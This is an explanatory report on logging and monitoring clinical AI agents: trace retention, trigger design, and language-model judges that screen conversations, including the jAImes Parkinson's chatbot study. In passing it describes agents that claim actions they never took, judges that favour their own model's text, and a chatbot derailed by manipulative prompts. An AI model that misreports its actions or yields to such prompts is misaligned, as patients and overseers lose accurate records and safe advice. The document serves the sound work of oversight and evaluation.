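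A reasoning trace can still be useful as a clue. Suppose it reads "the record lists methotrexate 10 mg daily". The reviewer can compare this with the search result, which contains no frequency, and see that the trace misstates the record, but she cannot tell from the trace why the model made the error. To test whether the missing frequency mattered, the team would have to run the case many times with and without the frequency and compare the drafts, which they can do only if the model is still available.

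### Full traces, storage and privacy

A full trace contains everything described so far, and Noori and colleagues expect a hospital to produce gigabytes to terabytes of MedLog data a day. The volume depends largely on the kind of AI. The Swiss model recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes and generated 223,840 records from 212 admissions. Logs from agents that work with text are easier to store. Over 11 months, Scout's tasks used about 90 billion recorded tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly four characters each, they would take up some 360 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. The hypothetical agent has nearly three times as many conversations a month as Scout but would probably read less in each, so storage costs alone are a poor reason to discard its traces.

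Privacy is the stronger reason, because a full trace copies parts of the medical record, repeats what the patient wrote in confidence and shows how individual staff behaved. Duke has Scout's users acknowledge that it logs their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. Suppliers also worry that detailed traces can reveal how they built a product. Noori and colleagues recommend encryption and role-based access, and suggest that a log can store references to clinical data instead of the data itself, as the Swiss pilot did.

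If a log refers to a record that later changes, the reference can mislead a reviewer. After the hypothetical near miss, the pharmacist might add "weekly" to the patient's medication list. A reviewer who followed the reference a month later would find the frequency there and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The reference has to lead to the list as it stood at 09:14. If the record system can't provide that version, the log should keep the few lines that the search returned.

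MedLog also lets a deployer vary how much detail it records. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full traces during a pilot and after each major update. In routine use, the deployer could keep a compact record of every invocation and store a full trace only for a sample, or when something signals a risk. Detailed material can also be deleted sooner than the summaries.

They acknowledge that collecting by risk fills the log with cases somebody already recognised as unusual. In the hypothetical practice, a pharmacist's edit would be an obvious signal, so the log would keep full traces of the errors she caught. Nobody checks messages, so one telling a patient to take methotrexate once a day would trigger no signal and leave only the compact record. The deployer therefore also needs full traces for a random share of ordinary conversations. Without them, it could also reduce its count of near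 misses by logging less.

A short retention period can also prevent reconstruction. If the practice deletes detailed traces after 30 days, they will be gone when the patient reaches hospital in the fifth week. The practice should keep them for at least as long as the harm usually takes to appear, which depends on the drug, though legal rules on retention may set other limits. No policy helps with AI outside the organisation's control, such as a chatbot the patient consults on her own phone.

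### The standards compared

Several standards cover parts of this work. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, includes two relevant formats: AuditEvent, which records who did what to which record, and Provenance, which records how a particular version of an entry came about. Engineers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to collect the timed steps of running software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, covers logging for all kinds of AI systems.

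| Standard | What one entry describes | What it would capture of the hypothetical event | What a reviewer might still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR AuditEvent | Access to a record, or a change in it | An account opened the medication list and saved a draft | The prompt and the model's version |
| FHIR Provenance | The origin of one version of an entry | The agent wrote the first draft, the pharmacist the corrected one | Messages to the patient, failed steps |
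| OpenTelemetry | One timed step in a program | Each model call and search, linked to the step that started it | Clinical outcomes, and any text the developers left out |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | An event selected for its risk | The draft and the pharmacist's override, if the organisation selected them | Whatever it did not select |
| MedLog | One invocation of a model | Up to nine fields, from the input to the outcome | Optional artifacts, outcomes that nobody linked |

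Noori and colleagues propose combining these standards, using OpenTelemetry to carry MedLog's messages and FHIR to link them to the right patient and clinician.

The draft ISO/IEC standard is the most general. A typical log entry under it has a time, a source, an event-type code, the content and a severity rating. Its example event types include a user overriding the system, and it also covers handovers between AI systems. Much of the information it specifies concerns technical errors, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, a German engineering association that also sells consulting on the subject. VDE lists error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The hypothetical methotrexate draft would produce none of these, because the software ran normally even though the dose was wrong. The log would contain an entry for the error only if the organisation had chosen to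 log overrides.

The standard was still a final draft in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). On an undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN already gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the European version as a final draft.

Under the 2025 draft, a risk assessment determines which events to log, and the technical documentation must justify the choice. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. After the first methotrexate near miss, for example, the hypothetical practice would have good reason to record whether the source record for each renewal contained a frequency. It could add this information for earlier conversations only if it had kept the text that each search returned.

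## Which signals in a log point to a near miss?

Nobody at the hypothetical practices could read 20,000 conversations a month, so reviewers depend on triggers to choose which ones to open. Hospitals were using triggers in medical records and order logs long before AI agents existed. Two of their methods are useful for log review, but both need to be adapted.

### Triggers in medical records

The best-known list of triggers is the Global Trigger Tool, which IHI developed in 2003 for adult hospital inpatients. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes how a team uses it. Every two weeks the hospital draws ten records at random from patients who have gone home or died. Two reviewers with clinical backgrounds, often nurses or pharmacists, look through each record for triggers, such as a readmission within 30 days. When they find one, they still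 have to decide whether care harmed the patient. A physician who has not read the records then confirms what they agreed on, including the severity of any harm, and answers their questions.

IHI built the tool to measure harm, and reviewers who use it leave out near misses. They grade events on an A-to-I scale devised for medication errors and count only those graded E or above, where the patient suffered at least temporary harm. The hypothetical methotrexate draft would be a B, an error that did not reach the patient, so they would not count it. As far as possible, they also leave out harm from missing care. They would count a stroke from a bleed caused by an anticoagulant, but not one that followed years of untreated high blood pressure. Log reviewers can use the same procedure but should drop both exclusions, since an agent that fails to pass on an emergency can do as much damage as one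 that drafts a wrong dose.

Log review also depends more on its triggers than the Global Trigger Tool does. The Global Trigger Tool uses triggers to help people read a random sample quickly, and *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* argues that their accuracy matters less than the sampling and the structured review. IHI removed some triggers in 2009 without invalidating hospitals' earlier figures, because hospitals count adverse events, not triggers. In log review, software checks every conversation for triggers, and reviewers mainly open the ones it flags. The choice of triggers therefore largely determines what reviewers find, and adding one can raise the count of near misses even if the agent has not changed.

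### Orders cancelled and entered again

A clinician who notices that they have ordered a drug for the wrong patient will usually cancel the order and enter it again for the right one. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used this sequence to find such errors from order logs alone. Its retract-and-reorder measure flags an order that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then enters for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

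To check the measure, researchers phoned the clinicians soon after the flagged orders and asked what had happened. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the interviews confirmed 76% of the flagged events as wrong-patient orders. This share is the measure's positive predictive value, and it means that about one flag in four was a false alarm.

The measure detected far more errors than staff report. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports an estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. In another study, staff voluntarily reported an average of nine per hospital in a year, according to CUIMC's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups*.

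The phone calls also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Only 10.6% came from clicking on the name next to the intended one in a list, which focus groups and surveys had suggested was the cause (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*).

Spector and colleagues, a group that includes Adelman, have extended the method to orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed. The changed detail indicates the type of error. Their measure for a wrong frequency is the closest to the methotrexate case. It counts orders that the clinician cancels within 30 minutes and then re-enters within 10 minutes. Interviewers reach the clinician within six hours and ask open questions that do not require the clinician to admit a mistake. Two other clinicians then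 classify the event and count it as a false alarm if they are unsure. In a preliminary analysis, 130 of 151 events were true frequency errors, a positive predictive value of 86%.

Shortening the windows to five and two minutes raised the value to 90%, but the measure then flagged only 5,643 events among 6.2 million orders, compared with 13,186. Many false alarms came from sensible changes of plan, for instance after a new laboratory result or because the pharmacy did not stock a particular strength. The size of the change can help separate these from errors. Changing an insulin dose from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what was available, but changing it from 3 to 30 is probably a correction.

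In its current form, the measure would fail to detect the hypothetical methotrexate near miss for three reasons. It excludes software-generated orders, it requires the same clinician to place and cancel the order, and its time window closes before the pharmacist's correction, 48 minutes after the draft. Spector and colleagues suggest that future versions could include orders that a different clinician cancels. No version can find an error that nobody noticed, because nobody will have cancelled the order, and the positive predictive value does not measure how many such errors there are.

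### Triggers for an AI agent

An agent's log also contains messages and tool calls, so there are more patterns to search for than in an order log. The table lists seven.

| Trigger | What it can catch | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician rejects a draft or edits it heavily | A wrong drug, dose or frequency that somebody noticed | A change of style, or of one acceptable treatment for another |
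| Somebody reverses an action within minutes | A renewal or booking for the wrong patient | The patient changed her mind, or a new result arrived |
| A filter blocks an output | A dangerous answer that the patient never saw | A correct warning that contains the forbidden words, such as "never take methotrexate daily" |
| Crisis language with no escalation | A patient who mentions chest pain or suicide and receives only a renewal | A figure of speech, or an event from years ago |
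| A tool error followed by a confident answer | An answer with no evidence behind it | A retry that worked, or an answer that did not need the tool |
| A claimed action with no matching tool call | A patient who believes the agent has alerted the practice when it has not | A call that the log records later or under another name |
| A repeat contact or emergency visit soon after | Bad advice that nobody noticed at the time | An illness that took its expected course |

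Tests with simulated patients suggest that several of these failures happen. For *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran ten language models as health agents through the same 1,200 scenarios at Amazon, and a panel of language models scored the conversations against criteria that clinicians had helped refine. The weakest models often reported actions they had not taken. The strongest failed on clinical safety or on the accuracy of their actions in only 1–3% of cases, by relying on unverified tool outputs or by leaving out crisis resources in an emergency. At that rate, the hypothetical agent would fail in 200 to 600 conversations a month, although real renewal requests may be easier than the test scenarios.

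Agents in these tests also often carried out administrative requests without asking about symptoms. An eighth trigger could therefore be a renewal or booking that goes through after the patient mentions a symptom and the agent does not ask about it.

Small choices in how a team writes a trigger can decide whether it works. The pharmacist's correction of the methotrexate draft changes a single word. Software that ranks edits by the amount of text changed would place it below a rewritten greeting, so "heavily" has to refer to changes in the drug, dose, frequency or route. The trigger for claimed actions can fail because of timing. In the hypothetical log, the agent tells the patient that the renewal is on its way to the practice, then makes the tool call that contains the draft. A rule that checks only earlier calls would wrongly flag this as a false claim, and would do so in every conversation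 with the same order.

Edits, reversals and blocks appear in a log when a person or a filter has changed or stopped something, so the near misses they reveal have already been caught. Software can find a missing tool call or an unanswered mention of chest pain even when nobody noticed a problem, because parts of the log don't match. None of the seven triggers would immediately flag a wrong dose in a message to the patient, so the team would also need rules about particular drugs, a language model that screens the messages, or the random sample.

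How many false alarms to accept depends on what the trigger is for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about testing agents, recommends missing as few rare safety incidents as possible, because people can easily discard the false alarms by hand. Its example is a coding agent that deletes a database, which anyone can recognise. Clinical cases are harder to judge, since a qualified person may need several minutes to decide whether an edit corrected an error or expressed a preference.

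The practices could validate each trigger as the order researchers did. They would ask the pharmacist on the same day why she changed a flagged draft, then calculate how often the flag was right, which is the trigger's positive predictive value. Adelman (2022) aimed for a value above 75% in the measures for wrong doses, drugs, routes and frequencies. That is a reasonable target for edits, which are common. A trigger for unanswered crisis language would be worth keeping even at a much lower value, because a single missed case could result in a death.

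### Predicting which answers users will reject

Users' ratings are another possible signal, but few users give them. At Stanford, clinicians and other staff can question a language model inside the health record and rate its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues used these ratings to predict which future answers users would reject (*Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, 2026). They first removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and tests, which left 878 ratings, a third of them rejections.

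Their prediction model is a simple statistical one that runs before the language model answers. It uses the question's text, the user's job and department, and which of two language models will reply. The researchers tested it on 19 weeks of later data, adding each week's ratings to the training set before predicting the next week's. Given one rejected and one accepted question at random, it gave the rejected one the higher risk about 72% of the time (an AUROC of 0.719), compared with 50% for guessing.

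A reviewer could set the prediction model to flag many questions or few. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 167 of the 168 questions whose answers users rejected, but also 248 of the 259 whose answers they accepted, so a reviewer would still have to read nearly everything. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 25 questions, 22 of them rejections, and missed the other 146 rejections.

Even a perfect prediction of which answers users will reject would not reliably identify dangerous ones. Unell and colleagues call rejection "a noisy construct" because users also reject correct answers that do not suit their needs. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40, although their questions were broadly similar. Physicians who gave reasons mentioned false information and missing details, so some of their rejections may well have concerned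 safety. But the prediction was almost as good without the text of the question (0.715), which suggests that it depended heavily on who was asking and which model answered. The prediction is also made before the answer is generated, so it cannot detect errors in that answer.

Users also accept dangerous output. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 67 of the 115 actively harmful recommendations found in the review at Penda Health reached the final clinical notes. If reviewers had looked only at advice that clinicians rejected, they would probably have missed more than half of the harmful recommendations. An edit is more informative than a rating because it shows what the clinician thought was wrong, but neither reveals a problem the clinician didn't notice.

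### When the final result is right

A clinician may approve an output because it is correct, even though the agent reached it in an unsafe way. Suppose an agent finds methotrexate 10 mg listed with no frequency and drafts a once-weekly prescription because that is the usual schedule. The pharmacist approves the draft and the patient takes the right dose. But the agent invented the frequency, and doing the same for a drug whose schedule varies between patients could produce a wrong prescription. The log would show no edit or reversal, but a trigger that compares each detail of the draft with the text the agent retrieved would flag the invented frequency.

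Chen and colleagues measured how often AI systems reach the right diagnosis through decisions that could have harmed the patient. They used 300 cases: 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. They divided each case into checkpoints and released the evidence in the order clinicians could have known it. At each checkpoint, the AI system had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next, without seeing what the real clinicians had thought. They tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

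A language model acting as judge rated the potential harm of every decision, from none to severe. It had the patient's final diagnosis but was instructed to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time. Clinicians then rated 300 of the 1,289 completed runs. Three people scored each decision independently, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The researchers weighted the clinicians' ratings to estimate the figures below for all the runs.

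Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% on the Chinese cases, 76.2% on MIMIC-IV and 39.6% on ASCENT included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest single model on the Chinese cases, reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6% of the time, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

In these percentages, one unsafe decision makes the whole run count as unsafe, so cases with more checkpoints offer more chances of failure. MIMIC-IV had the most checkpoints per case (5.8 on average) and ASCENT the fewest (2.7), which probably explains part of the difference between their percentages. The systems were also replaying old cases, and nobody acted on their advice. In a hospital, a nurse or doctor might have ordered the test that the system left out.

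Omitted urgent actions were the most common failure in the Chinese cases, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. Omissions are hard to write triggers for because they leave no entry to search for. Software can find one only if somebody has specified what should have been in the log, as with the trigger for crisis language without escalation.

The judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings, so a count based on the judge alone would have more than doubled the apparent rate. Agreement between the two was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the judge rated the potential harm as severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71.0% of the time. Clinicians also disagreed with each other about harm. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their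 agreement was only 0.16, so the reference ratings represent one panel's standard, and other panels might rate the same decisions differently.

### After somebody corrects the error

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a correction. They stopped each of 150 runs at its first serious error and let the same system continue from that point under different conditions. In one, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it received a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. Clinicians rated the next two decisions without knowing which feedback the system had received.

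| What clinicians found | After a bare rejection | After an explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system resolved the original error at its next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The system resolved the error, and its next decision was defensible and contained nothing potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

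The explained correction was clearly better than a bare rejection at repairing the error, and it worked about equally well in prose or in a structured form. But 30.2% of continuations after an explained correction introduced new potentially unsafe elements, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 19 percentage points, and some new problems would have arisen under any feedback because the system kept making decisions. Explanations are still worth giving, because far more runs returned to a defensible decision with one.

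The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on a correction after new evidence had made it out of date. As support, they report that claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. They present this as a pattern and call for larger experiments to establish the cause.

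Reviewers should therefore not close a case just because somebody intercepted the error. In the hypothetical methotrexate case, the pharmacist edits the draft and the agent receives no feedback, so the percentages above do not apply directly. But her edit changes only one prescription. The patient's medication list still lacks a frequency, so the agent may draft a daily dose again next month. The agent may also have told the patient "once a day" in a message that the pharmacist never saw. If she had rejected the draft without a reason and the agent had produced another, the reviewer would need to read the second draft as closely as the first, because rejection without a reason resolved only about a quarter of the errors in the experiment.

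An explained correction also needs follow-up. Suppose the pharmacist tells the agent that this patient takes 10 mg once a week, and the agent keeps the note for later renewals. Two months later, the rheumatologist stops the drug because of a falling blood count. If the agent still relies on the pharmacist's note, it may draft a renewal with the right frequency for a drug the patient should no longer take. A reviewer would see this only by comparing each later renewal draft with the patient's record as it stood that day.

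## How well does automated screening find dangerous conversations?

Most triggers would miss the hypothetical message that tells a patient to take methotrexate once a day, because nobody edits or rejects it. A language model can screen the text of all 20,000 conversations a month, and several groups have tested how many of the dangerous ones this finds.

### How a language model screens a log

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used a language model as a judge, meaning that it rated another system's output. Nearly all controlled the judge with a written prompt, most often built around a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each rating means. The criteria for the hypothetical agent could include whether every drug, dose and frequency in a message matches the patient's record, and whether the agent responded to any symptom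 that needed urgent care. Li and colleagues expect ratings to be hard to interpret clinically if the prompt mentions only overall "quality".

Software sends the judge one conversation at a time, ideally with the relevant part of the patient's record. The judge returns a verdict with the same fields for every conversation, so that other software can sort and count the results. For the hypothetical message, the verdict might give the type of problem (wrong frequency), the possible harm (severe), a recommendation (human review) and a reason ("The agent advised daily methotrexate, but the patient has rheumatoid arthritis, for which people take it weekly"). The reason helps the reviewer decide where to look first, but like an agent's written reasoning, it can be wrong even when the flag is right.

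The team also sets the threshold at which a verdict sends a conversation to a person. It could ask for review only when the judge reports possible severe harm, or whenever the judge reports any doubt. Because a judge may give different verdicts on the same conversation, the team can also run it several times and decide how many positive verdicts trigger a review. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) ran a judge four times on each of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In one batch, it flagged a conversation if at least three of the four runs found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Requiring only one positive run would have missed fewer such conversations but given the clinicians more to read.

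In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend this division of labour, in which automated judges screen often and cheaply and people review the flagged cases. They add that the judges need validation and continuing oversight.

### Why the judge should be a different model

If the hypothetical agent wrote "daily" because its underlying model has learned something false about methotrexate, a judge built on the same model may accept the answer for the same reason. Li and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. Models from one family have similar training data and gaps, so a judge from that family may give a high score to an error that neither model can recognise. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), which tested a judge on answers to patients' questions about surgery, also lists self-preference as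 a known problem, meaning that a judge gives higher ratings to text from its own model.

Choosing a model from another supplier reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because many models share much of their training text, as Kellogg and colleagues point out. A specialised medical model is not necessarily better. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on 416 faulty logs, made by inserting errors into correct logs of clinical agents. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

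The judge also should not rely entirely on the agent's account of its own work. When Ghafouri showed the judges the agent's reasoning, they did no better overall, and their detection rate for wrongly reported clinical values fell by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps a plausible explanation made the wrong value look right. Access to the clinical evidence made the judges significantly more reliable. A judge of the hypothetical message should therefore see what the search of the patient's record returned, and the team should test whether the judge does better without the agent's reasoning.

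### The jAImes study

Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, screened every conversation from a public medical chatbot and then checked what the screening had missed. The chatbot, jAImes, answers questions about Parkinson's disease on the website of Parkinson Stiftung, a German non-profit foundation. One agent, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, talks to the user. For medical questions it calls a second agent, using Mistral Small 3.2, which is instructed to answer only from 221 documents. The system is instructed not to interpret symptoms as a diagnosis, recommend doses or suggest changes in treatment. If a user is suicidal, it should offer support and point the user to emergency services. Clinicians tried jAImes informally for about six months before its launch, but nobody ran a formal validation study.

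The researchers, most of them neurologists at the University Hospital Würzburg, analysed all 2,035 conversations from 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. Most were short, and 42% consisted of a single question and answer. In the team's method, CARE-LLM, a judge screens every conversation and people review those it flags. Clinicians also read a random sample of the conversations that the judge rated good. The team then assigns each confirmed failure to a class with its own remedies.

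The judge was Mistral Medium. Lange and colleagues call it independent because it was not part of jAImes, but it comes from the same company as the model that drew answers from the documents, so the two could miss the same problems. The developer of jAImes also wrote the rubric. For each conversation, the judge listed the topics, summarised what happened, noted gaps in the document collection and rated the answers good, partially adequate or inadequate. It also recommended for or against human review and gave a reason.

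The judge rated 1,803 conversations (88.6%) good, 224 partially adequate and eight inadequate, and it flagged 212 for review. Negative or mixed user feedback added another 12, for a total of 224 (the match with the number rated partially adequate is a coincidence). Florian Lange read these, excluded those with only non-critical gaps in knowledge, and sent the remaining 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events.

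The same neurologists read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 rated good. They found critical errors in 4% of them (95% interval, 1.6% to 9.8%). Lange and colleagues sorted the nine events into three classes.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Among the 45 conversations sent to the neurologists | Among 100 random conversations rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundary | The documents don't cover the question, and the system gives a confident answer anyway | 1 | 4 |
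| Robustness | A manipulative or misleading prompt throws the system off course | 1 | 0 |
| Escalation | The system fails to follow its emergency instructions when a user is in crisis | 3 | 0 |

All four errors in the random sample concerned medication. In one conversation, jAImes inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease. In another, it gave a wrong duration for prolonged-release levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug. It also recommended amantadine for tremor, although that is not a first-choice treatment, and misidentified a preparation of levodopa and carbidopa as selegiline.

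The flagged conversations yielded no confirmed medication errors. The one knowledge boundary failure among them was wrong information about a clinical trial and where its lead researcher worked, and the user in that conversation had already given negative feedback. Lange and colleagues write that the missed errors revealed no new types of failure. That is true of the broad types, but a team that read only the flagged conversations would not have learned that jAImes gave wrong advice about drugs.

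The three escalation failures involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In two, jAImes gave emergency contacts but did not otherwise respond as its instructions required. In the third, the user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or other direct support. The operators strengthened the crisis instructions, and when they later re-tested this conversation, jAImes responded as intended. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the re-test confirms only that this failure was fixed, because other parts of the system had changed too. They also did not measure how much jAImes's answers vary when a user repeats a question, so one good response is weak evidence that the next would be good.

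### How many errors might the judge have missed?

If 4% of all 1,803 conversations rated good contained a critical error, that would be about 72 conversations, or about 29 to 177 using the interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. These totals are calculated from the published percentages, and Lange and colleagues do not report them.

Lange and colleagues warn that the 72 and the five confirmed events cannot be added to give an incidence for all conversations, because the two counts come from different groups. The neurologists also read every conversation in the random sample but only 45 of the 224 in the review group. The sum therefore can't be used to conclude that screening found about one critical event in 15.

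This difference may explain why the neurologists confirmed critical events in a smaller share of the review group (2.2%, or 5 of 224) than of the random sample (4%). If the judge's flags were useful, the review group should have had the higher share. Chance could also explain the gap, because there were so few events. Some of the 179 conversations that never reached the neurologists may also have contained errors they would have called critical. For a fair comparison, they would have had to read a random sample of those conversations too.

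The 4% also differs slightly from the false-negative rate of the unflagged group. The judge rated 232 conversations below good but flagged only 212, so at least 20 of the 232 received no flag. Only 224 conversations went to review, so at least eight of the 232 went unreviewed. A team can avoid this gap by sampling at random from all unflagged conversations, whatever their rating.

### How far to trust the result

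The judge ran only once, after the 129 days had ended. Lange and colleagues state that nobody monitored conversations live and that the team had no way to intervene in an emergency. Someone who expressed suicidal thoughts in November could have waited four months before anyone noticed that jAImes had not responded properly. The study therefore shows what screening can find in old logs, but it did not test whether screening could have helped anyone in time.

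The paper describes the final decisions as independent because the two neurologists had no commercial, financial or governance ties to the developer or the foundation. But both neurologists are co-authors of the paper, along with the developer and the foundation's president. Lange, who had designed the CARE-LLM framework, cut the 224 conversations to 45. Each of the 179 exclusions was also a decision about safety, and nobody else checked them. Having a second reviewer read some of the excluded conversations would have shown how much depended on his judgement.

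In the random sample, each neurologist read a separate set of 50 conversations, which let them cover more but left unknown how often they would have agreed. They had not trained together and discussed only the borderline cases. After that discussion, they confirmed four of the five conversations they had first marked as critical. If they had confirmed the fifth, the estimated number of critical conversations among all those rated good would have risen from about 72 to about 90. They also marked events of very different severity as critical, from a researcher's wrong affiliation to a suicidal user who received no crisis contacts.

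Users of jAImes are anonymous, so nobody could find out whether any of the nine events harmed someone, and none can count as a confirmed near miss. The team reconsidered anonymity after finding the missed crisis but kept it, because people may be more willing to disclose stigmatised problems if nobody can identify them.

These weaknesses make the rate uncertain, but the judge still gave a good rating to four conversations that contained medication errors. Specialists read those conversations in full and agreed that the errors were critical.

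### Why high agreement can hide missed cases

Most research on judges measures how often they agree with experts. In 13 studies that Li and colleagues compared, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa and reported values from 0.59 to 0.88.

These figures are weak evidence that a judge can find rare dangers. If 1% of the hypothetical agent's conversations were dangerous, a judge that passed every conversation would agree with the experts 99% of the time while missing every dangerous one. That judge's kappa would be zero, which would reveal the problem, but a moderate kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly false alarms or missed dangers. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. In one study in the review, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51%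 of the time. Another review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), found that the studies with human validation typically used only three validators.

Sensitivity, the share of dangerous conversations that the judge flags, is the more useful measure for screening. Calculating it requires enough conversations that clinicians consider dangerous, and ordinary samples contain few. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) therefore assembled 72 answers to prompts that were likely to produce unsafe answers, such as prompts that left out clinical information or forced the model to commit itself. The judge caught six of seven unsafe answers in one group and the only one in another. Eight unsafe answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers selected the answers without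 looking at the judge's verdicts, so the selection did not favour the judge.

How researchers choose the test cases can change the sensitivity considerably. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to search the logs of medical agents that discuss a case together. It looked for ten kinds of failure, including factual claims unsupported by the case. Three medical experts checked its verdicts on 400 cases and found a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity, the share of sound cases it correctly passed, of 80.8%.

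But Zhu and colleagues chose 200 cases that the judge had flagged as failures and 200 that it had not. The experts found 48 false alarms in the first group and six missed failures (3%) in the second. If the same judge flagged only 50 of 1,000 logs in routine use, and these rates stayed the same, 38 of its flags would be correct and it would miss about 28 failures among the other 950 logs. Its sensitivity would then be about 57%. This example is not a result from the paper, but it shows how a small percentage of misses becomes important when the judge passes most of the logs, as it did at jAImes.

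In the Ash study, clinicians initially read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the chatbot's own safety filter had missed. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all but three of those. An earlier version of *Beyond Simulations* describes the resulting failure rate as a lower bound, because the clinicians did not read conversations the judge had passed. The later version adds a blinded review of 600 random conversations and reports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 600, or 0.5%. Across 20,000 conversations, the true number of failures could therefore plausibly be anywhere from three to about 100.

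### What judges notice and what they miss

At jAImes, the judge flagged conversations with explicit suicidal thoughts, and 176 of its 224 partially adequate ratings were associated with gaps in the documents. Both problems are often visible in the conversation, because the user writes about suicide or the chatbot's reply states that information is missing. But recognising that memantine was the wrong recommendation would have required knowledge of how doctors treat dementia in Parkinson's disease, and the answer itself may have contained no warning sign.

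Other studies point to a similar weakness. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases, found substantial agreement between a judge and physicians on safety and correctness but weak agreement on whether answers followed guidelines. Recommending amantadine for tremor ahead of a first-choice treatment is an example of failing to follow guidelines. Li and colleagues also report that judges may rate fluent writing highly despite factual errors and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. In one study they reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when it checked medical concepts in their original form (a kappa of 0.78), but agreement fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

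Judges can also be too strict. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on unsafe diagnostic decisions, the judge rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as clinicians did. A team can't assume that a new judge will be too strict or too lenient, so it has to test the judge on the kind of conversations it will screen.

Even a judge that correctly flags a conversation may misidentify the problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b on patients' coded medical records rather than an agent's logs. The model had to find medication problems and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician assessed its output for 277 patients.

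The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem (100% sensitivity) and correctly passed 59 of the 71 in whom the clinician found none (83.1% specificity). However, it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Its whole output was right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 it correctly passed.

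One patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model identified the interaction and recommended withholding methotrexate, but it missed that this could cause a relapse of a serious condition and that asking a specialist was safer. In several other cases, it missed that a patient on methotrexate was not receiving folic acid, which doctors commonly prescribe with it to reduce side effects. Such a patient could still count as detected if the model found another problem.

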